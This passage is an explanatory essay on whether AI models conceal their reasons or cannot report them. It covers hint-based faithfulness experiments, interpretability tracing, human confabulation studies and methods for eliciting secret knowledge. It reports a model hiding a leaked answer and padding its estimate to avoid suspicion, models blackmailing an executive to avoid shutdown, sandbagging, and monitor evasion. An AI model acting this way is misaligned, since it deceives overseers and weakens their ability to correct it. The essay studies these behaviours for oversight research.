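# Telling whether an AI model is withholding its reasons or cannot report them

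## Why a missing explanation is hard to interpret

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude nearly always give a fluent reply when asked why they recommended a treatment or how they solved an equation. Such a reply is a self-report, a term that covers anything a model says about its own reasons, internal states, abilities or likely behaviour. Self-reports are sometimes false, and they often leave out what mattered most. It is hard to work out why, because two different explanations can fit the same text. The model may be concealing a reason it could state, or it may have no access to that reason. In the second case, information about what caused the behaviour never reaches the process that writes the self-report, so no question could bring it out without supplying the answer.

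Two cases from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, show the difference. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 again within this longer conversation and found the same components at work, so the model had not switched methods. Its account is half right, since it does look up 6 + 9, but the researchers found a rough estimate instead of carrying.

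The other case comes from the system card (the safety report a developer issues with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Anthropic had told an early version not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote an overly broad search query that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the source, and widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning in writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic found such cover-ups only rarely, and none in the final version.

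In the case of the leaked answer, the model could plainly have given the true account, because it wrote in its reasoning that it now had the data and also recorded a motive for keeping quiet. In the case of the sum, Haiku probably could not have. It had nothing obvious to gain by hiding its arithmetic, and it gave the standard textbook explanation. That looks like confabulation, which is a plausible explanation that does not derive from the real cause, offered by a speaker who does not know it is false. Some doubt remains because Lindsey and colleagues report asking the question in only one form. The mismatch shows that Haiku's answer was wrong, but a different question might still have elicited the true account.

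Both verdicts also rest on evidence that evaluators often lack. Without the tracing, Haiku's explanation would seem honest and correct, and without the written reasoning, the leaked figure would look like a good estimate with a sensible margin of error. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that tracing takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Written reasoning takes much less effort to read but does not always help. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint and found that in 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. In those cases, evaluators cannot tell from the text alone whether the model hid its reason or had no access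 to it.

In a further 55.4% of Young's cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer left it out. Young suspects this is a side effect of training rather than deliberate concealment. If developers reward a model only for its final answer, it may learn to drop the hint from the part that users see. Young does not test this hypothesis, but it adds a third possibility, that a model able to report something may leave it out because training made that the default.

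An overseer's next step depends on whether a model is withholding its reasons or cannot report them. If the model is concealing its reasons, the overseer has grounds to distrust its other statements and perhaps to restrict its work. If it cannot report them, demands for honesty will only produce another plausible story, and the overseer has to get the information some other way. Mistaking a harmless gap for a lie does harm, and so does missing a lie. Many overseers now rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, warned that this gives a false sense of security if influences can act on a model without showing up there. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the written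 reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in around 8% of training episodes. That kind of pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which is where the leaked answer came to light.

### How a model produces a self-report

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Within the stack, attention layers move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and other components process the information at each position. The numbers the model computes in these layers are its activations. The "near 92" and "ends in 5" in the addition example are patterns in these numbers, and the word "carry" need not appear anywhere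 among them.

Researchers can test whether such a pattern affects the model's output by changing it. Lindsey and colleagues found that the component for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active when Haiku completes an academic citation for volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. Haiku predicts 1995 as the year. When they swapped in the component for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

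When a user asks the model how it got its answer, the model generates its reply in the same way as any other text. It has no log of its earlier computation to print out, but attention lets later positions use activations from earlier ones, so a true report is possible in principle. Whether the model gives one depends on whether training has taught it to put the relevant activations into words. The architecture limits this, because a result that appears in a late layer at one position can feed only the layers above it at later positions.

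Training gives little reason to expect such a route. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. In that text, people who explain how they added two numbers describe carrying the 1. The model learns to produce such explanations by imitation, but it learns to add through repeated small adjustments to its internal weights that favour whatever gives the right sum. Lindsey and colleagues point to this difference to explain why Haiku can add without insight into how it does so.

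Developers then post-train the model to behave as a helpful assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good responses. Post-training changes what a model says about itself, sometimes directly. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an invented-sounding name, Michael Batkin, and asked what sport he plays. With no conversational format, the model guessed pickleball. As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Tracing showed that components promoting "can't answer" are active by default in assistant conversations, and that other components switch them off when the model recognises a name. But the model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one he did not write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the default. Whether a model says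 "I don't know" therefore depends on a separate mechanism, and may not match what the model knows.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card raises a similar worry, that a model's answers about its own circumstances may repeat phrasings from the training data or express whatever feelings training rewarded. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, opened 54% of these answers with the words "This is a question I". In Mythos Preview, no repeated five-word sequence appeared in more than 8% of responses. Anthropic took the drop as a modest reason to trust self-reports more, but still called their reliability highly uncertain. That caution seems right, since varied wording can be as unrelated to the cause as stock wording.

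The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is a harder case. It is also called thinking tokens or a reasoning trace. The model generates it like any other text but reads it back as it continues, so it can be part of the working as well as a description of it. Lindsey and colleagues found that the steps Haiku wrote matched its internal computation in some cases but not in others. They matched when it found the square root of 0.64. When asked for the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, Haiku claimed to use a calculator it did not have, and the tracing suggested that it guessed. When the user proposed an answer to a hard problem, it worked backwards from that answer and invented steps that led there.

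*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) goes further and argues that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning, only a verbal product of it. That is too strong as a general claim. The square root is a counterexample, and the same article reports evidence that the written steps contribute more to the answer on harder problems and in models tuned for reasoning. But the argument is a fair warning against assuming that a chain of thought matches the model's reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe the mistake as treating words that training has paired with a process as a report on that process, and they compare it with a finding about people.

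### What people can and cannot report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments in which researchers manipulated a possible influence on people's behaviour and could compare its effect with what people reported. In one, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice. In another, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. The pairs doubled the rate of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they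 liked the box.

Even correct reports were suspect in a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Many were stuck until Maier, wandering about the room, casually set one cord swinging, after which they typically thought of a pendulum within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. But Maier had shown some people a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

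Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a reason apply a theory of what usually causes that sort of behaviour, without looking inward, and are right when the theory happens to fit. The best evidence is that people who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same guesses about what influenced the subjects as the subjects themselves did, errors included. So an accurate self-report is not enough to show that someone has access to the causes of their behaviour.

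In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly handed over the other photograph and asked people to explain their choice. People did not notice most of the swaps and defended a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details that only the substituted face had. Those details cannot have caused the original choice, so this effect, which psychologists call choice blindness, is cleaner evidence of confabulation than the stockings experiment.

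Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers in the stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The best-known demonstration that people lack access to their reasons therefore does not rule out that some of them were withholding those reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection, arguing that sceptics confuse a decision process with the causes acting on it. On that view, a shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings and settling on a pair without knowing that position had influenced the comparison.

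*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) is the most useful reply here. It argued that people can report what they attended to, because it passes through short-term memory, but start inferring when asked about something they never attended to. That explains the shoppers, and it also predicts that reports should be good when, for example, people think aloud during a task rather than answer general questions after many trials. Skills that have become automatic leave few intermediate steps to report. Ericsson and Simon also distinguished strong reports from weak ones. If a person merely agrees that they used subgoals to solve a problem, that is poor evidence, since they could agree without remembering how they solved it. If they name particular subgoals that fit the other evidence, the information probably came from memory.

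Much of this applies to models too. A model can reread whatever it has written in its chain of thought, much as a person can recall something they attended to a moment ago, and the leaked answer was available in this way. The model added 36 + 59 without writing any steps, which looks more like an automatic skill. Post-training weakens the comparison. People do learn what is polite to admit, but nobody had systematically rewarded the stocking shoppers for explaining themselves in a particular way, as developers do with models. A model may have the information and still give the trained answer, and the experiments on people offer little help in recognising when that has happened.

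## The possible causes an evaluator has to separate

To conclude that a model is strategically withholding a reason, an evaluator has to establish four things:

1. Influence: the factor helped to cause the output.
2. Access: the model has access to that factor when it gives its report.
3. Omission: the report leaves the factor out or contradicts it.
4. Consequence: the omission exists because of what disclosure would bring about.

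The leaked database answer seems to meet all four conditions, since Mythos Preview's written reasoning mentioned both the leak and a motive for hiding it. Trained non-disclosure meets the conditions of influence, access and omission, but the model omits the information by default and would do so even if disclosure had no downside for the model. Inability to report involves influence and omission without access. Haiku's story about carrying the 1 is probably an example.

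Access is the hardest of these to establish. In many experiments the factor is a hint in the prompt, which the model can reread, but a model can see a hint without having information about its effect, as Nisbett and Wilson showed with word pairs. Even when a model's report is correct, the model may have inferred it from the prompt, as an outsider could. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this problem in experiments where models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. A model also lacks access when it stores a fact but cannot retrieve it.

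### Innocent explanations

A model can leave a factor out of its explanation without hiding anything. The factor may have had no real influence, for instance because the model would have reached the hinted answer anyway. The model may also misread the question. "Why did you choose B?" can mean "What caused you to choose B?" or "What is the best argument for B?", and a model that answers the second question will leave out the hint.

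Sometimes the answer format leaves a model no room to explain its answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines a test in which the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. A model that knows the answer but picks a wrong letter seems to be lying, but Google's Gemma 3 27B frequently added a note admitting that it had deliberately chosen the wrong letter to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. Smith and colleagues think it was looking for a middle ground between refusing and obeying the instruction to reply with a letter.

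Brevity can have a similar effect. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any explanation in words compresses what the model computed, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They drew 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, that chance came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B in batches of 16, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or was a set of black squares marking an option, larger batches made little difference.

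The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds because, if every question had the same rate, only about 13% of single explanations would need to mention the hint to reach that figure. Repeated sampling shows that a model can mention a hint, but a model with a trained habit of leaving hints out might mention them just as often. If a model never mentions a hint, it could be concealing the hint or unable to access it.

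### What each cause predicts

To tell the causes apart, an evaluator can change the wording of the question, what the model stands to lose, the channel it answers in (its reasoning, its final answer or another persona) or the model's training. The table gives the expected result in each case.

| Cause | New wording | Lower stakes | New channel | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic withholding | Little change, unless the model misses the point of the question | More disclosure | Disclosure where the model expects no overseer | Disclosure, or better concealment |
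| Trained non-disclosure | Disclosure if the wording avoids the trained cue | Little change | Disclosure outside the trained format or persona | Disclosure after general honesty training |
| Inability to report | Another story, no more accurate | Little change | No true account anywhere | At best, a newly learned report |
| Misread question | A clearer question fixes it | Little change | Little change | Not needed |
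| No room in the format | Little change | Little change | More room fixes it | Not needed |
| No real influence | Mentions only if the question suggests the factor | Little change | No reliable mention | Risk of false confessions |

None of these results is conclusive by itself. Lowering the stakes, for instance, will get a strategic model to reveal its reasons only if it believes the stakes are lower. New wording can make a model's answers franker without showing that the model has access to its reasons. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, and how often "capable AI agents in general" would. Models put the rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves. But when the models could see the exact test questions, their answers about AI agents in general predicted their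 own behaviour about as well as their answers about themselves did. The franker answers may therefore reflect general knowledge of AI assistants. Results from training are also hard to interpret, because when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the behaviour changed too, so a tuned model was partly describing how it had behaved before the tuning.

### Honesty and accuracy

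A false self-report can be honest if the model believes it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact. The model also answers three neutral prompts about the fact, plus two questions on related details if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief.

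Another language model identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions. The model being tested is honest if its statement under pressure matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the truth. It counts as evasive if it dodges the question under pressure, and as having no belief if its neutral answers conflict, but neither counts as lying. In results from early 2025 covering 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

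The same comparison works for self-reports if the proposition is about the model's own reasons. The truth is whatever caused the behaviour, the belief is the reason the model gives when nothing is at stake, and the statement is what it tells an overseer when disclosure would have bad consequences. Haiku's account of its sum would count as honest but inaccurate.

MASK was not designed to make all the distinctions needed here. It counts only explicit falsehoods, not omissions. This fits the traditional view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), that people can deceive by staying silent but cannot lie without making a statement. Many missing explanations are silences of this kind, so MASK does not count them. MASK also treats the model's answers to neutral prompts as its beliefs. If training has taught a model to give the same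 false answer whenever a topic comes up, it will give that answer to the neutral prompts too, and MASK will classify it as honest but mistaken.

An evaluator also has to determine whether the model means to deceive anyone. MASK builds a motive for deception into its scenarios but does not check that the model acts on it. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it added stage directions such as "I snap to attention", and Smith and colleagues suspect that it took the exercise for fiction. Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using a question meant to remove the pressure, and its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. So GPT-4o could usually tell that it had said something false, but it could have done so even if it was only playing a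 role.

A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. If the prompt really had changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was not a lie, even though it contradicted what Gemini says in other conversations.

### Hard cases

Training that punishes a model for mentioning a topic can teach it to avoid the topic without representing any goal. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor each time, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely, given such narrow training, that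 it had picked up a reflex. A reflex fails the consequence condition, because the model doesn't need to represent the monitor. It also fails the access condition if the model cannot tell that nationality affected its wording, which would make this a case of inability to report rather than trained non-disclosure.

Censored Chinese models are a clearer example of trained non-disclosure. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. The models frequently stated falsehoods but occasionally answered correctly, and they could identify their own false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model could. The questions are about history rather than the models' reasons, but the results show that a model can give a trained falsehood even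 when it is able to answer correctly. The study's honesty techniques did not vary the consequences to the model of answering truthfully, so the results do not rule out strategic lying. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that hidden underperformance on capability tests can also arise without strategy, for instance from a botched attempt to remove a dangerous skill.

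A model is harder to judge if its training rewarded a false self-description until the model no longer represented the truth. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to call the sky green might still know better, might sincerely believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. It is lying only if it knows better. A model that no longer represents the truth cannot report it. Its description is an honest report of a false belief, so asking it to be candid would achieve nothing.

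This possibility affects much of the research on lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known behaviour, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. So they trained their own, including one that learned to act on the belief that the user is female while denying that belief. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny this, then answered that it had no information. Its training had included reasoning of this kind, so the reasoning alone proved little. The researchers therefore tried new tasks, such as translating a diary-like sentence into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on two versions of Qwen assumed the gender they had been taught in 60% and 78% of cases.

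That is good evidence that the information was still there. But Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in such checks, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore verify a lie only if the model reveals the truth in some setting. If a model hid the truth in every setting, they could not distinguish it from one that no longer had the information.

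A model may also conceal something in one persona and disclose it in another. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret and deny knowing it. One of the most effective ways to extract the secret was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. In their example, the assistant refuses to reveal the secret but bets that the user can guess it, and the model then completes a user reply that begins "Yes, it's". The idea is that training ties the secrecy mainly to the assistant persona. Casademunt and colleagues had similar success when they dropped the chat format and let Qwen3 continue a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" evades a question and an "Unbiased AI" answers it.

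In these cases the model has access to the information, because another way of asking brings it out. The difference between personas is also evidence against strategic withholding. If the same overseer reads everything, a model that cared about the consequences would gain little by withholding the information as the assistant while revealing it as the user. This evidence is not conclusive, since a strategic model might not notice that another character was revealing the information. When a persona confesses to a motive instead of revealing a known fact, it may be making the motive up, so an evaluator still needs independent evidence of what caused the behaviour.

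### Whether withholding has to be intentional

In one sense, even the loan model left out nationality because of the consequences, since a training penalty for mentioning nationality shaped its behavior. But if a past penalty were enough, nearly all trained non-disclosure would count as strategic. The consequence condition therefore has to concern what disclosure would lead to now, given the information available to the model. Whether this requires an intention is a version of an old dispute about deception.

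The case for requiring an intention starts from the traditional definition of deceiving, which is intentionally causing a false belief while knowing or believing it to be false. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who passes on a mistake in good faith would be a deceiver. Its entry *Self-Deception* (2006) reviews two more arguments from philosophers who study self-deception. An intention explains why people seem responsible for deceiving themselves but not for an innocent error. It also explains why people deceive themselves about only some of the many things they want to be true. Both arguments also apply to models. An overseer who distrusts a model for concealing something assumes that it did more than follow a habit, and a model that hides one awkward fact while volunteering others seems to be choosing what to hide.

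Other philosophers hold that behaviour can serve to withhold information from others without anyone intending it. D. L. Smith defines lying by its function, as behaviour that serves to give others false information or deprive them of true information. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allow that people can deceive unintentionally, and by omission. The best argument for this view comes from self-deception. If it required an intention, people would have to be fooled by a trick they knew they were playing on themselves. Non-intentionalists such as Alfred Mele avoid this paradox. In one of their examples, Allison misreads the evidence that her daughter has learning difficulties because the false belief calms her fear, and she needs no plan to deceive herself. Non-intentionalists can also explain why people deceive themselves in some cases and not others, because people may be biased only where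 one kind of mistake would be worse for them than the other. *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception* (Lynch, 2017) takes a middle position, that people deceive themselves through intentional actions but without intending the deception. Similarly, a model might aim for a high score and leave out whatever would lower it, without aiming to mislead anyone.

For an evaluator, sensitivity to consequences is the more useful standard, as long as it means more than having a function. A stick insect's camouflage has the function of fooling predators, but the insect cannot turn it off. Smith and colleagues call this passive deception and contrast it with tactical deception, such as a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the opponent is likely to think. Between the two they place conditioned deception. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has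 got it into the garden before. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the behaviour is probably conditioned. Similarly, a model that has only learned to withhold a reason in response to a cue, such as wording typical of evaluations, will go on responding to that cue. A model that withholds a reason strategically should become more open when disclosure no longer has bad consequences for it, even in situations unlike those in its training.

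The two standards are nearly the same under one account of intention. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing beliefs to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior. By that measure, a model that keeps changing what it discloses as the consequences change already has most of what an intention requires. Anyone who thinks an intention needs an explicit inner plan will want more evidence, such as written reasoning about the overseer. The leaked answer came with such reasoning, which is the strongest evidence an evaluator can hope for. But an evaluator who always insisted on it would clear any model that can conceal its reasons without writing down why.

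## Establishing what drove the answer

Before asking why a model left out its reason, an evaluator has to find out what the reason was. The model's own statements are a poor guide, even when it seems to admit a motive. In one fictional test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning includes sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such sentences affected the decision. The researchers deleted them from the reasoning of four models and had each model continue from that point, repeating this until the idea no longer reappeared. The decisions hardly changed, whereas sentences in which a model worked out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues do not regard this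 as conclusive, but an evaluator who concluded from the sentence about survival that survival was the motive would probably be wrong.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation unsound if it cites a factor that had no influence, and incomplete if it omits one that did. Neither fault is visible in the text, so finding them takes an experiment that changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. In an example the paper takes from earlier research, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the genders, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often credited age or skills but never gender.

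### The hint experiment

The gender swap works only if someone already suspects gender. The hint experiment avoids the guesswork by planting the cause. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
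4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

The share of the remaining cases in which the model mentions the hint is usually called the faithfulness rate. Disclosure rate would be a better name, for reasons explained below.

The third step matters most. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, point out that an answer matching the hint is evidence of influence only if the model changed its answer to match. Wrong hints make this easier to establish, because models seldom give a randomly chosen wrong answer without a hint. In the paper's checks, two small models did so less than 10% of the time on common-sense questions and less than 1% of the time in maths.

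An evaluator also cannot assume that a hint will make the model more likely to give the hinted answer. The same two models' accuracy in maths fell from about 56% to about 30% when Ferreira and colleagues gave them the correct answer as a hint.

### Subtracting chance

Some switches to the hinted answer are not caused by the hint. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so when no answer is much more likely than the others, a model may change its answer from one run to the next and give the hinted one by chance.

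Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 questions, then asks each one again with a hint that suggests a different answer from the model's first. The model switches to the suggested answer on 200 questions, and 80 of those 200 explanations mention the hint, a raw disclosure rate of 40%. The evaluator then asks all 1,000 questions again without the hint, and the model gives the answer the hint had suggested on 40 of them. So about 40 of the 200 switches could have happened anyway, and the hint caused at least 160.

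Nobody can tell which 40 answers the hint didn't cause. If none of the explanations for those 40 mentions the hint, all 80 mentions come from the 160 answers it did cause, and the true disclosure rate is 80/160, or 50%. If all 40 mention it, only 40 mentions come from the other 160, and the rate is 25%. The true rate is therefore between 25% and 50%.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that such bounds hold whenever the hint is the only difference between the two sets of runs. Let p₁ be the rate of hinted answers with the hint (here 0.20) and p₀ the rate without it (0.04). At least a share R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the hinted answers given with the hint is due to it (here 0.8). If D is the raw disclosure rate, the true disclosure rate lies between (D + R − 1)/R and D/R, with a lower bound below 0 replaced by 0 and an upper bound above 1 replaced by 1.

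The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to describe hints in its reasoning. On one set of logic problems, the model's monitoring score rose by 12.45 points using the upper bound but fell by 6.22 using the lower.

Choosing hinted answers that the model would never reach by itself closes the gap between the bounds, whereas asking more questions does not. Questions with open-ended numerical answers work well for this. *CRoS* (2026) describes a problem whose answer is 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, or 0.234375. When metadata in the prompt suggested 0.24609375, one model wrote out the correct multiplication but gave the hinted figure as the result. It is very unlikely to have reached that figure by chance. Researchers can also repeat every question many times. Macar and colleagues asked each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and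 kept the 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely.

Many studies count every switch to the hinted answer, including any that happened by chance. *Lie to Me*, the largest of the experiments described below, does this too, but its published error rates allow a rough estimate of how many switches chance could explain. One of the weaker models, Nemotron-Nano-9B, got 27.6% of the questions wrong without a hint. Each question had three wrong options and Young picked the hinted one at random, so the model would have chosen it about 9% of the time anyway. It switched to the hinted answer in 25% of hinted runs, so chance could explain at most a little over a third of its switches. The real share is probably much smaller, because Young used settings that make a model's answers more repeatable.

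### What the experiments have found

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed the bias without mentioning it in their explanations. Reasoning models, which came later and are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, mention such influences more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without such training.

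Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six types of hint and reported lower figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason for the omissions.

*Lie to Me* extended this to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, from nine model families. Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions with the same six types of hint. One type only reordered the options. The other five added text to the prompt and produced 10,276 switches. Young used two automated judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate pipeline, to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The pipeline searched for telltale phrases, then passed the remaining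 cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
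| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

These rates are for the reasoning text. Final answers mention hints much less often. According to Sonnet, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests several reasons for the difference, including more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more generous judge. Hint wording probably matters. Luo and colleagues used casual remarks as hints, such as a user mentioning that they liked one of the options. Two 2026 models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, credited these remarks in their explanations only 22.5% and 12% of the time, respectively.

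Using wrong hints may also make models look more open than they are. Young cites an experiment by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints on logic puzzles 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model may comment on a hint because it notices something wrong, and a correct hint gives it nothing wrong to notice.

### How much depends on the judge

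The 69.7% and 82.6% figures come from the same explanations. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) attributes the gap to what each judge counts as acknowledgment. A typical explanation notes that the professor suggested B, goes through the chemistry, and concludes "I also arrive at B". The phrase search counts the mention of the professor as acknowledging the hint. Sonnet looks for a statement that the hint was a reason for the answer, finds what seems to be an independent analysis, and counts the hint as unacknowledged. On the professor hints, 883 explanations counted as acknowledging the hint under the pipeline but not under Sonnet, and only two did the reverse.

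The choice of judge also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 according to the pipeline but seventh according to Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. These shifts contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable. The choice of judge also weakens the paper's suggestion that models find it harder to admit to social pressure than to rule-breaking. That pattern holds in Sonnet's results, but in the pipeline's results models acknowledge the professor's opinion more than any other hint.

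Young had no human labels to settle which judge was right. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge, a small open model, with human readings of 100 explanations. Most of the explanations did not credit the hint, so the judge could agree with the human readings 80% of the time while finding only 31% of the ones that credited it.

An evaluator can diagnose the cause better by separating three outcomes: the explanation never mentions the hint, mentions it without admitting its influence, or admits the influence. In Young's published counts, the two judges agreed that the explanation failed to acknowledge the hint in only 1,069 of the 10,276 cases, about 10%. Those are the best candidates for concealment of the hint itself. The professor example belongs in the second group. The model disclosed the hint, but if it chose another answer without the hint, its claim to have reached B independently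 is probably false. Nisbett and Wilson's students, who could recall the word pairs, were in a similar position.

### Whether an explanation can be faithful without naming the hint

Zaman and Srivastava, who see explanations that omit a hint as incomplete rather than unfaithful, looked for other signs that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The hint test flagged at least 80% of switches in the three smaller models they studied. They then ran two other tests on the flagged explanations.

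The first test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the model then abandoned the hinted answer, the reasoning must have been contributing to it. When black squares marked the hinted option, Llama-3.2-3B changed its answer in 58 of 95 cases on one set of questions. When the metadata contained the answer, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer in only 1 of 659 cases, so its reasoning there seems to have contributed very little.

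In the second test, the researchers trained a model to forget one step of its reasoning, then asked for the answer again without any written reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations they could test this way had at least one step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. This takes two comparisons, each starting from the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it sees the plain question and its original reasoning:

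- Direct effect: the change in that probability when the question gains the hint but the reasoning stays the same.
- Indirect effect: the change when the question stays plain but the reasoning is what the model wrote under the influence of the hint.

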